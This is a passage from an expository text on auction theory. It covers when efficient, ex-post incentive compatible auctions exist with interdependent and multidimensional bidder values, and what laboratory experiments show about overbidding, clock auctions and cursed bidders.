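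They also describe a weaker requirement, interim strategy-proofness, which generally allows more rules. Under it, reporting truthfully must be a bidder's best choice whatever strategies the rivals use, but only on average over the rivals' types. Feng and Wu cite a 1988 result by Williams and Radner that even this requirement rules out efficient auctions when signals can take any value in an interval and values are at all interdependent.

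*Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (2023) calls ex-post incentive compatibility combined with ex-post participation "the strongest possible solution concept" for interdependent values. That description is fair when signals are finely graded, but not in the three-signal auction. A seller cannot create the same exception by asking firms to round their reports to 0, 1/2 or 1, because a firm whose test gave 0.74 would still need to know its rival's true signal to tell which report was best.

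## Bidders who know both a private and a shared part of the value

In the generalised Vickrey auction, each firm reports a single number. But a firm bidding for an oil tract may know both its drilling cost and the result of its own oil test, and only the test result matters to its rivals. Suppose two firms each know a private part p and a shared part c, and each values the tract at its own p plus both c's. The shared parts add the same amount to both firms' values, so an efficient auction gives the tract to the firm with the higher p.

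Suppose firm 2's private part is 0.4. Firm 1 may have low drilling costs and a poor test result, so that (p, c) is (0.6, 0.2), or high drilling costs and a good test result, so that (p, c) is (0.2, 0.6). Firm 1 should win in the first case and lose in the second. But the tract is worth 0.8 + c₂ to firm 1 in both cases, where c₂ is firm 2's shared part.

### Why no payment can separate the types

Let k be the extra cost to firm 1 of winning rather than losing, which can depend on firm 2's report but not on firm 1's. The cheap driller will report truthfully and win only if k is at most 0.8 + c₂, and the expensive driller will report truthfully and lose only if k is at least 0.8 + c₂. So k must equal 0.8 + c₂, which makes both drillers indifferent between winning and losing.

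Even this cost does not work for all types. A firm with (0.5, 0.2) should win, although the tract is worth only 0.7 + c₂ to it. A firm with (0.3, 0.6) should lose, although the tract is worth 0.9 + c₂ to it. So k would have to be both at most 0.7 + c₂ and at least 0.9 + c₂, which is impossible.

Asking only for Bayesian incentive compatibility does not help if the firms' signals are independent. Firm 1's average gain from any report depends on its true signals only through p + c. Two types with the same sum therefore face the same choice and must win equally often, except at isolated sums where firms are indifferent. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, give this auction as an example and credit Eric Maskin with noticing the problem in 1992. They add that efficiency is impossible even if a rival's test affects a firm's value very slightly, though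 the loss of surplus is then small.

The seller can still run a reasonable auction by ranking firms by p + c and charging the generalised Vickrey price, which is p₂ + 2c₂ if firm 1 wins. Reporting truthfully is then a best response at every realisation of types. If all four signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the winner's private part averages 0.617, compared with 0.667 under an efficient allocation and 0.5 if the seller tossed a coin. No Bayesian incentive compatible auction does better in this case, because a firm's chance of winning can depend only on its p + c.

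### An equality in place of an inequality

Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem covers cases where every part of a person's information matters to that person. Suppose a government must route a pipeline north or south. Firm 1 has tested both routes and knows that the northern one is worth n to it and the southern one s. The northern result affects firm 2's value as much as firm 1's, but the southern result doesn't affect firm 2. Apart from the test results, firm 2 values the southern route 0.6 more than the northern one.

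The northern route is efficient if 2n − s is above 0.6. If (n, s) is (0.3, 0.2), then 2n − s is 0.4 and the government should choose the south. If (n, s) is (0.8, 0.7), then 2n − s is 0.9 and the government should choose the north. But firm 1 prefers the north by 0.1 in both cases, so its incentive to ask for that route is the same.

The problem disappears only if firm 1's information affects total surplus in the same proportions as it affects firm 1's own value. This happens with private values, or if each piece of information matters equally to everybody. Otherwise, Jehiel and Moldovanu show, the ratio of the two effects has to be exactly right, which would be a coincidence. When each bidder has a single signal, an efficient rule requires only an inequality, a version of single crossing, which many sets of values satisfy.

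A seller could not get round this by coding both of a firm's signals as one number. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that such a code exists but that values would then jump up and down as the number rose, so the results for single signals would not apply.

### When only a constant rule remains

Ranking firms by p + c works because one unit of c is always worth one unit of p to a firm, whatever its rival knows. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved in *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* that such cases are exceptional. When people have multidimensional signals and interdependent values, then for almost all ways values could depend on signals, a rule without lotteries is ex-post incentive compatible only if it chooses the same outcome whatever people report.

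One of their examples, which Bikhchandani also uses, shows why. Suppose firm 1 has tested how much oil there is and firm 2 has tested how good it is, so the shared part of the value is the product of their results, c₁c₂. Firm 1 values the tract at p₁ + c₁c₂ and firm 2 at p₂ + c₁c₂. The seller must always sell to one of them. Each firm faces a price that depends only on the other's report, and we assume prices change smoothly.

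Suppose firm 2's signals are (0.4, 0.5) and firm 1's price is then 0.70. Firm 1's types (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8) both value the tract at 0.70, so both are on the boundary between winning and losing. Because the seller always sells, firm 2 must also be on the boundary when it faces either type.

If firm 2's test result rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its value against (0.6, 0.2) rises by 0.02, so it stays on the boundary if its private part falls to 0.38. Firm 1 must also stay on the boundary. It now values the tract at 0.72, so its price must be 0.72 when firm 2 reports (0.38, 0.6). Against (0.3, 0.8), the higher test result adds 0.08 to firm 2's value, so firm 2 stays on the boundary if its private part falls to 0.32. By the same reasoning, firm 1's price must be 0.78 when firm 2 reports (0.32, 0.6).

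So firm 1 would pay less against a rival with a higher private part. If firm 1 has (0.5, 0.4), it values the tract at 0.74 and would beat a rival with (0.38, 0.6) but lose to one with (0.32, 0.6). The first rival could then win by understating its private part. The same contradiction arises if the starting price of 0.70 is replaced by any other price at which firm 1 sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the seller has to choose the winner in advance.

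Jehiel and colleagues describe the general problem using rates of information substitution, which measure how much of one signal makes up for a loss of another. Ex-post incentive compatibility requires some of these rates to be the same for all bidders. This requirement gives a system of differential equations that most valuation functions do not satisfy.

Later work has tested how much the result depends on its assumptions. The original proof requires utility to be linear in money and differentiable. Hashimoto (2008), in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, drops both assumptions for two people and two alternatives and finds that still only constant rules can be implemented. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, find that without payments or lotteries, ex-post implementation is impossible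 unless values are almost private or almost common. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, give an example that avoids the impossibility under a weaker kind of truthfulness, in which each strategy only has to be best given what the mechanism itself reveals.

### A seller who may keep the good

The argument about the boundary fails if the seller may keep the tract, because firm 1 can then stop winning without firm 2 starting to win. Bikhchandani noticed that the 2006 theorem requires at least two people to care about the choice between any two outcomes. In an ordinary auction, only firm 2 cares whether the tract goes to firm 2 or stays with the seller.

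Bikhchandani uses this freedom to build an auction that does respond to reports. With firm 2's signals again fixed at (0.4, 0.5), the types of firm 1 that value the tract equally form an indifference curve, here a straight line on which p₁ + 0.5c₁ is constant. Firm 2's value, 0.4 + 0.5c₁, still varies along the line because it depends on firm 1's test.

The pivotal indifference curve is the one on which firm 2's highest possible value equals firm 1's value. In this example, it is the line where firm 1's value is 0.9. When firm 1's type is (0.4, 1), which is on this line, firm 2's value is also 0.9. Firm 1 wins if its type is above the line, and pays 0.9. In general, firm 1 pays p₂ + c₂ when it wins, and firm 2 pays p₁ + c₁ when it wins.

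A firm above its pivotal curve values the tract more than its rival does, so the two firms can never both win. A firm 1 with (0.9, 0.4) values the tract at 1.1, pays 0.9 and gains 0.2. A firm 1 with (0.6, 0.2) values it at 0.7 and loses. Firm 2 then also loses, because it values the tract at 0.5 and faces a price of 0.8, so the seller keeps the tract even though both firms want it.

If all the signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the seller keeps the tract 39% of the time, and the average surplus is lower than if the seller always gave the tract to firm 1. But the seller earns 0.42 on average, whereas a seller who always gives the tract to firm 1 cannot charge anything without risking a loss for some type.

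Bikhchandani shows that no other ex-post incentive compatible auction sells more often without ever choosing the firm with the lower value. The seller can do better by allowing some sales to that firm. If each firm's price is its rival's p + c² instead of p + c, prices are lower and sales more frequent, since c is at most 1. If firm 1 has (0.5, 0.2) and firm 2 has (0.4, 0.8), firm 2 wins even though it values the tract at 0.56 and firm 1 values it at 0.66. But no ex-post incentive compatible auction without lotteries does at least as well as this one at every realisation of types and better at some.

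| Rule | Chance of a sale | Average surplus | Ex-post incentive compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the tract to firm 1 | 100% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Price equal to the rival's p + c | 61% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Price equal to the rival's p + c² | 88% | 0.82 | Yes |
| Highest value always wins | 100% | 0.92 | No |

The pivotal construction works for any number of bidders if higher signals never lower values and each bidder's signals affect their own value at least as much as anyone else's. It also extends to several goods if a bundle is never worth more than its parts bought separately. But it requires that losers not care who wins. If firm 1 would even slightly prefer that the tract stay with the seller rather than go to firm 2, the 2006 theorem applies again, though Bikhchandani notes that auctions of this kind remain approximately ex-post incentive compatible.

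### When each firm's information matters little

With many bidders, the seller may be able to allocate the tract efficiently while giving firms very little reason to lie. *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2013) calls a bidder informationally small if that bidder's report is unlikely to change the estimate of the shared part by much once everyone else has reported truthfully.

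Suppose the shared part of the value is 1 if the tract is rich and 0 if it is poor, and both are equally likely. Each firm has its own private part of the value and a test that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent across firms. The seller uses all the test reports to estimate the chance that the tract is rich. The firm with the highest private part wins and pays what the tract is worth to the firm with the second-highest private part.

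We saw in the last section that a winner can lower this kind of price by understating its signal. With three firms, a firm with a "rich" test result can lower the estimate by 0.22 on average by reporting "poor". With eleven firms, the same misreport lowers the estimate by only 0.0024, because the other ten tests usually determine it almost completely.

The seller can remove the remaining temptation to lie by paying a small reward to each firm whose test report matches that of another firm chosen at random. A firm that saw "rich" has an 82% chance of a match if it tells the truth and an 18% chance if it lies. With eleven firms, a reward of 0.004 is enough, and the seller pays at most 0.044 in total. With three firms, each reward would have to be about 0.35 to keep a likely winner honest, and the total could exceed the most that the shared part can be worth.

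With these rewards, the auction is efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible. It is only approximately ex-post incentive compatible, because about 0.15% of the time the other ten tests split evenly, and a lie then lowers the price by 0.8. McLean and Postlewaite allow for this by requiring only that a lie be very unlikely to gain a bidder more than a very small amount. They prove that if signals are independent given the true state, the total reward shrinks towards zero as the number of bidders grows.

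Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility result does not apply here because the firms' test results are correlated. The rewards use this correlation, as Cremer and McLean's entry fees do, but they are small and no firm has to pay one. The seller still needs to know how accurate the tests are.

### The worst case with interdependent values

Because ex-post incentive compatibility is so restrictive, the seller needs a good reason to insist on it. Chung and Ely's worst-case argument for dominant strategies assumed private values. Yamashita and Zhu (2022), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, show that a similar argument supports ex-post mechanisms if interdependence is only cardinal. This means that a rival's information may change how much a firm would pay at each of its own signals, but not how those signals rank by willingness to pay. The oil tract in the last section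 meets this condition, because a higher signal always meant a higher value. A seller who doesn't know the firms' beliefs therefore cannot guarantee more revenue there than the best ex-post auction earns.

The argument can fail when interdependence is ordinal, meaning that a rival's information can reverse the order of a bidder's types by value. Suppose firm 1's refinery suits either light oil or heavy oil, with equal probability. The tract is worth 2 to firm 1 if the oil suits its refinery and 1 if not. Firm 2 has no use for the tract but has tested the oil, which is equally likely to be light or heavy.

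In an ex-post incentive compatible auction in which firm 1 never loses money, the seller has to treat light and heavy oil as separate cases. In each case, firm 1 values the tract at 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the seller earns at most 1 on average. The seller can earn more by offering two contracts before revealing firm 2's test result. One charges 2 for light oil and 1 for heavy, and the other charges 1 for light and 2 for heavy. Firm 1 is willing to buy because one of the contracts always charges exactly what the tract is worth to it. It may prefer to gamble on the other contract, but the seller earns 1.5 on average from either.

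This revenue is the same whatever Firm 1 believes about the chance of light oil, as long as its belief is independent of the actual test result. If Firm 1 secretly knew the result, it would choose the contract that charged 1, and the seller would again earn only 1. Yamashita and Zhu prove a stronger result for ordinal interdependence, which is typical when bidders know both a private part of the value and a noisy signal of a shared part. They show that, in general, some mechanism that is not ex-post incentive compatible earns strictly more on average than the best one that is, whatever bidders believe about one another's beliefs.

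## Laboratory auctions

A rule that makes truthful bidding optimal helps bidders only if they realise that truthful bidding is optimal. Experimenters can test whether participants bid truthfully by choosing how much the prize is worth to each of them. They tell each participant that value, pay the winner their value minus the price, and compare the bids with the prediction.

### Sealed bids and rising prices

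With private values, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in both sealed second-price and ascending auctions. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987) tested both in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*. Participants knew their own values, and a high value made it more likely that rivals had high values too. Prices in the ascending auction closely matched the prediction after a short period of learning, but prices in the sealed auction remained about 11% above the predicted level.

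In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) looked at sealed bids in more detail. Business and economics students in Houston bid in groups of five or ten, with values equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $28.30. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were within five cents of it and 6% were below. With ten bidders, 58% were above. Participants typically bid about a dollar more than their value, whether it was high or low. Only two of the 21 participants bid exactly their value in every round for at least the last five rounds.

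These participants did respond to the rules. In first-price auctions with five bidders, 92% of bids were below value, as they should be. Kagel and Levin also invented a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. With five risk-neutral bidders, the equilibrium bid is a third above value, and 90% of bids were above value.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, points out that the 1987 experiment had only two groups of bidders in each format. He repeated the comparison with 144 students in groups of four, 18 groups for each format. A participant's value was the sum of an amount shared by the group, between $10 and $110, and a private amount between $0 and $20. After ten rounds, each group played ten more with an unfamiliar variant of its auction, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and paid the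 second-highest bid plus that amount. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy in both variants.

The table shows the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid truthfully.

| Auction | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | $8.04 | $4.99 |
| Ascending | $3.19 | $1.77 |
| Sealed, unfamiliar variant | $3.99 | $3.69 |
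| Ascending, unfamiliar variant | $1.83 | $1.29 |

If everyone had bid truthfully, the winner would have gained about $4 on average in the standard auctions. The average error in the sealed auction was larger than this gain, even in the later rounds.

### Obviously dominant strategies

Li explains the difference with a stricter version of dominance. Li compares a strategy with each alternative from the first point where the two would lead a bidder to act differently. The strategy is obviously dominant if, in every such comparison, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. An auction is obviously strategy-proof if every bidder has such a strategy.

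Suppose the tractor is worth 60 to the farmer, and the price in an ascending auction has reached 40. If the farmer quits now, they gain nothing. If they stay and plan to quit at 60, at worst they also gain nothing. Once the price reaches 60, staying can't gain them more than quitting would. The farmer can work this out without thinking about the rivals.

Now suppose the farmer is choosing between sealed bids of 60 and 65. The worst result of bidding 60 is to lose and gain nothing. The best result of bidding 65 is to win at a price of, say, 5 and gain 55. The truthful bid therefore fails the test, even though it is dominant. Bidding 60 against a rival who bid 5 would also have gained the farmer 55, but the farmer sees this only by comparing the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

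Li shows that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who cannot reason case by case would recognise it as dominant. In a second-price auction, such a person knows only that each bid either loses or wins at a price no higher than the bid. This is also true of an auction that chooses the winner by a lottery favouring high bids and usually charges almost nothing, where a bidder would gain by bidding above their value. A person who can't tell the two auctions apart has no reason to bid truthfully in either.

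Obvious strategy-proofness also describes what a seller can achieve by promising each bidder only what they can check, so a seller who invents rival bids can give bidders a reason not to bid truthfully in a sealed second-price auction but not in an ascending one.

For a single good with private values, Li finds that the obviously strategy-proof rules are essentially clock auctions. Prices may differ across bidders, but each bidder's price can only get worse. Li (2019) corrects a corner case in this theorem in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. With several goods, requiring obvious strategy-proofness can reduce surplus, even if the goods are substitutes and types are independent. In that case, some obviously strategy-proof rule still achieves at least half of the efficient surplus on average.

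### What makes the clock work

An ascending auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways. To separate these differences, experimenters in Berlin repeated Li's two auctions in 2017 with the same values and added three intermediate formats, with about 70 participants in each format. In one of the new formats, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise, and each bidder dropped out automatically when the clock reached their bid.

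Their results for the two original auctions were almost identical to Li's. But after the first three rounds, about half of the improvement came from letting participants watch the clock after their bids were final, which does not make truthful bidding obviously dominant. Letting participants decide during the auction does make truthful bidding obviously dominant, but it accounted for only 12% of the improvement, which was not statistically significant. The rest, almost 40%, came from showing participants how many rivals were still bidding, which should not matter with private values.

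Live bidding helped in the first few rounds, when participants in every format bid too little, except in the unfamiliar variant, where it did not help even at the start. Li's measurements have therefore held up better than his explanation of them. The Berlin results also suggest that a seller who needs sealed bids could get much of the benefit by replaying the auction on a clock afterwards.

Harstad (2000), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, found that people who had bid in an ascending clock auction later bid closer to their values in sealed second-price auctions. Those who had bid only in sealed auctions still overbid substantially.

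### Why people bid too much

People may overbid because they enjoy winning, which would make the prize worth more to them than the experimenter intended. The same enjoyment should make them stay too long in an ascending auction, but bidders there soon stop doing so. Kagel and Levin conclude that this explanation works only if winning is more enjoyable with sealed bids. They also reject the idea that bidders with low values overbid to make the winner pay more, because bidders with high values overbid by just as much.

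Another task in Li's experiment gave a similar result. Four participants divided four prizes, worth at most $1.25 each, in a random order of priority. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and each received the highest prize on their list that was still available. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy, but 36% of games did not produce the allocation that would have resulted if everyone had followed it. When participants instead took turns picking a prize, only 7% of games produced the wrong allocation. The prizes had the same total value however the participants divided them, so a desire to win or to harm others cannot easily explain the difference.

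A second explanation is that a bidder loses little money by overbidding. If five bidders in the Houston auctions each bid a dollar above their value, the winner pays a dollar more, which costs each bidder 20 cents per auction on average. But one bidder who stopped overbidding while the others continued would save only about two cents, because the extra dollar changes who wins only when the two highest values are very close. Kagel and Levin calculate that winners in five-bidder auctions lost money only a quarter of the time, so bidders could easily conclude that a higher bid improves their chances at no cost.

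Weak penalties help explain why overbidding persists, but not why it is worse with sealed bids, since staying in an ascending auction a dollar past one's value costs just as little on average. Overbidding is less severe in ascending auctions because the mistake is easier to see, as EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* explains. A bidder who stays past their value and wins always loses money, and can see the price pass their value while there is still time to quit.

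The remaining explanation is that people do not reason case by case. This fits the results from ranked lists and sealed auctions, but the Berlin results suggest that watching the auction unfold can partly make up for the lack of such reasoning. Li adds that several standard models of limited reasoning cannot explain the data, because they predict truthful bidding whenever it is a dominant strategy. Another standard model, in which people make more mistakes when mistakes cost less money, seems to predict larger errors in ascending auctions than in sealed ones, but Li found the opposite.

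Participants may learn to imitate one another even if they never learn to bid truthfully. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a new analysis of the Houston data, finds that people overbid just as often in later rounds, but by more similar amounts, so the person who values the prize most wins it more often. If everyone overbid by exactly a dollar, the allocation would be efficient and the price would be a dollar too high.

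### When a neighbour knows part of the value

With interdependent values, staying in an ascending auction is no longer obviously dominant. In the oil tract example, a firm that follows the equilibrium can lose money if its rival stays in too long, whereas a firm that quits loses nothing.

In *An experimental analysis of auctions with interdependent valuations* (2001, published as an article in 2004), Kirchkamp and Moldovanu tested such an equilibrium in six sessions with 12 to 18 participants each. Each auction had three bidders, arranged as if around a table. The prize was worth a bidder's own signal plus a fraction of their right-hand neighbour's signal. Signals were equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Each round consisted of 8 to 10 auctions, after which the groups changed, and each session included eight rounds that counted for payment. The fraction changed only between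 rounds and was most often one half.

Suppose the fraction is one half, and bidders 1, 2 and 3 have signals of 24, 0 and 16. Bidder 2 sits to the right of bidder 1, bidder 3 to the right of bidder 2, and bidder 1 to the right of bidder 3. The prize is worth 24 to bidder 1, 8 to bidder 2 and 28 to bidder 3.

In the ascending auction's equilibrium, everyone at first plans to stay until the price reaches 1.5 times their signal. Bidder 2 therefore drops out at 0, and bidder 1 learns that the prize is worth exactly 24 to them. Bidder 3 does not yet know their own value, because it depends on the signal of bidder 1, who is still bidding. If bidder 1 dropped out at a price of P, bidder 3 could infer a signal of P and a value of 16 + P/2. This value exceeds P whenever P is below 32, so bidder 3 should stay until the price reaches 32. Bidder 1 drops out at 24, and bidder 3 wins.

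No bidder would regret this outcome after learning the signals, and the same is true for any other signals. In a sealed second-price auction, by contrast, everyone should bid 1.375 times their signal. Bidder 1 then bids 33 and wins, although bidder 3 values the prize more.

Kirchkamp and Moldovanu also used a clock for the sealed auction but hid rivals' decisions, so the two auctions differed only in what participants could see. Bids in the sealed auction averaged only 1% above the prediction. The clock may have helped keep bids close to it, as it did in Berlin. In the first stage of the ascending auction, participants planned to stay in until the price was about 17% too high.

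After one bidder dropped out, the results depended on the remaining bidders' positions. Those in bidder 1's position, who could calculate the value, came fairly close to the prediction. They should have stayed one point longer for each extra point of their own signal, and on average they stayed about 0.66 points longer. Those in bidder 3's position should have stayed two points longer, but the estimates imply only about 0.37. They also barely reacted to the price at which the first bidder had dropped out. A higher price should have made them more cautious, because their remaining rival might have been staying in because of the departed bidder's signal rather than the rival's own.

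The ascending auction was nevertheless more efficient in all six sessions when the fraction was one half. The improvement came in cases like the example, where the bidder with the highest signal did not value the prize most. Revenue was about the same in both auctions, as predicted, and bidders gained more in the ascending one.

Good outcomes do not show that participants followed the ex-post equilibrium. Suppose bidders in bidder 3's position ignored all the information and stayed in the auction until the price reached the highest value the prize could have. If the fraction were 0.9, the right bidder would still win the ascending auction 95% of the time, compared with only 55% for the sealed auction in equilibrium. If the fraction were one half, the figure would be 75% for both. This mistake therefore does fairly little to stop the right bidder from winning the ascending auction, though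 the bidder who makes it may lose money.

### Cursed bidders

Mistakes about value can be expensive when the prize is worth the same to everyone. In laboratory first-price auctions of this kind in the late 1980s, inexperienced bidders suffered from the winner's curse and lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine rounds, when they should have gained $1.90.

Eyster and Rabin proposed a model of this mistake in 2005. A cursed bidder predicts how rivals will bid but does not fully connect their bids with what they know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. The bidder behaves as if the good were worth

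χ × (its average value given the bidder's own signal) + (1 − χ) × (its actual value given all signals).

If χ is 0, the bidder makes no mistake. If χ is 1, the bidder learns nothing from winning.

The model does not explain all overbidding. With private values, a cursed bidder still knows what the good is worth to them, so the model predicts truthful bids in a sealed second-price auction. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) found another mistake, in auctions for lotteries with uncertain payoffs. Participants estimated the payoffs fairly accurately when they only had to price a lottery, but expected substantially more when they had to bid for it. Someone whose only mistake was to learn nothing from winning would give the same estimate both times, so competition itself seems to raise expectations.

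*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) designs auctions in which cursed bidders report truthfully and never lose money. We can apply its method to the oil tract, which is worth s + t/2 to firm 1 and t + s/2 to firm 2. If χ is 1, firm 1 thinks the tract is worth s + 0.25, whatever t is.

Suppose the firm with the higher report wins. To keep firm 1 truthful, winning must cost it t + 0.25 more than losing, because the tract seems to firm 1 to be worth that much when its signal is just high enough to win. But if s is 0.3 and t is 0.2, firm 1 would pay 0.45 for a tract worth 0.40. The seller therefore also gives firm 1 a payment of 0.15, whether it wins or loses. This payment depends only on firm 2's report, so it does not affect firm 1's incentives. Firm 1 pays a net 0.30 and gains 0.10.

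A firm receives 0.25 minus half its rival's report if that report is below 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Firm 2 therefore receives 0.10 for losing, and the seller keeps 0.20. In an ordinary second-price auction, the seller would earn about 0.58 on average from two fully cursed firms and 0.50 from two firms that made no mistake. Protecting the cursed firms from losses reduces the seller's average revenue from them to about 0.46.

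The seller can even lose money. If the signals are 0.1 and 0.05, the winner pays 0.075 but the loser receives 0.20. Chen and colleagues prove that, in typical settings, a seller who must never run a deficit cannot make any such payments. To see why, suppose both firms report 0, so nobody buys. The seller has no money to pay anyone, so a firm cannot receive a payment when its rival reports 0. Without that payment, the firm might lose money by winning, so the seller cannot let it win either. The seller therefore earns nothing when one firm reports 0, and cannot pay that firm, whatever the other reports.

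The seller can thus never offer a payment that must be available to a firm reporting 0, and has to refuse every sale that would require one. Here, the seller can sell the tract only when both signals are at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time and produces about 35% of the efficient surplus. The result is the same for any χ above 0, because even a slightly cursed firm would need a small payment.

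Chen and colleagues show that with many bidders, the best rule of this kind achieves at least half of the efficient surplus for a class of values that includes weighted sums of signals. But if the tract is worth the highest signal, the seller can never sell it. The winner's own signal is then the true value, and because a cursed winner thinks the others' signals might add to it, the seller would have to pay the winner in every sale.

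Unlike in the generalised Vickrey auction, the seller also has to know χ and the distribution of signals. Suppose the seller designs the rule for fully cursed firms, but firm 1 makes no mistake. If the signals are again 0.3 and 0.2, firm 1 would gain 0.10 by reporting truthfully, but 0.15 by reporting 0.1, because it would lose the auction and keep the payment. Kirchkamp and Moldovanu's results suggest that choosing a single χ would be difficult, because their participants handled the same kind of information much better in one seat than in another.
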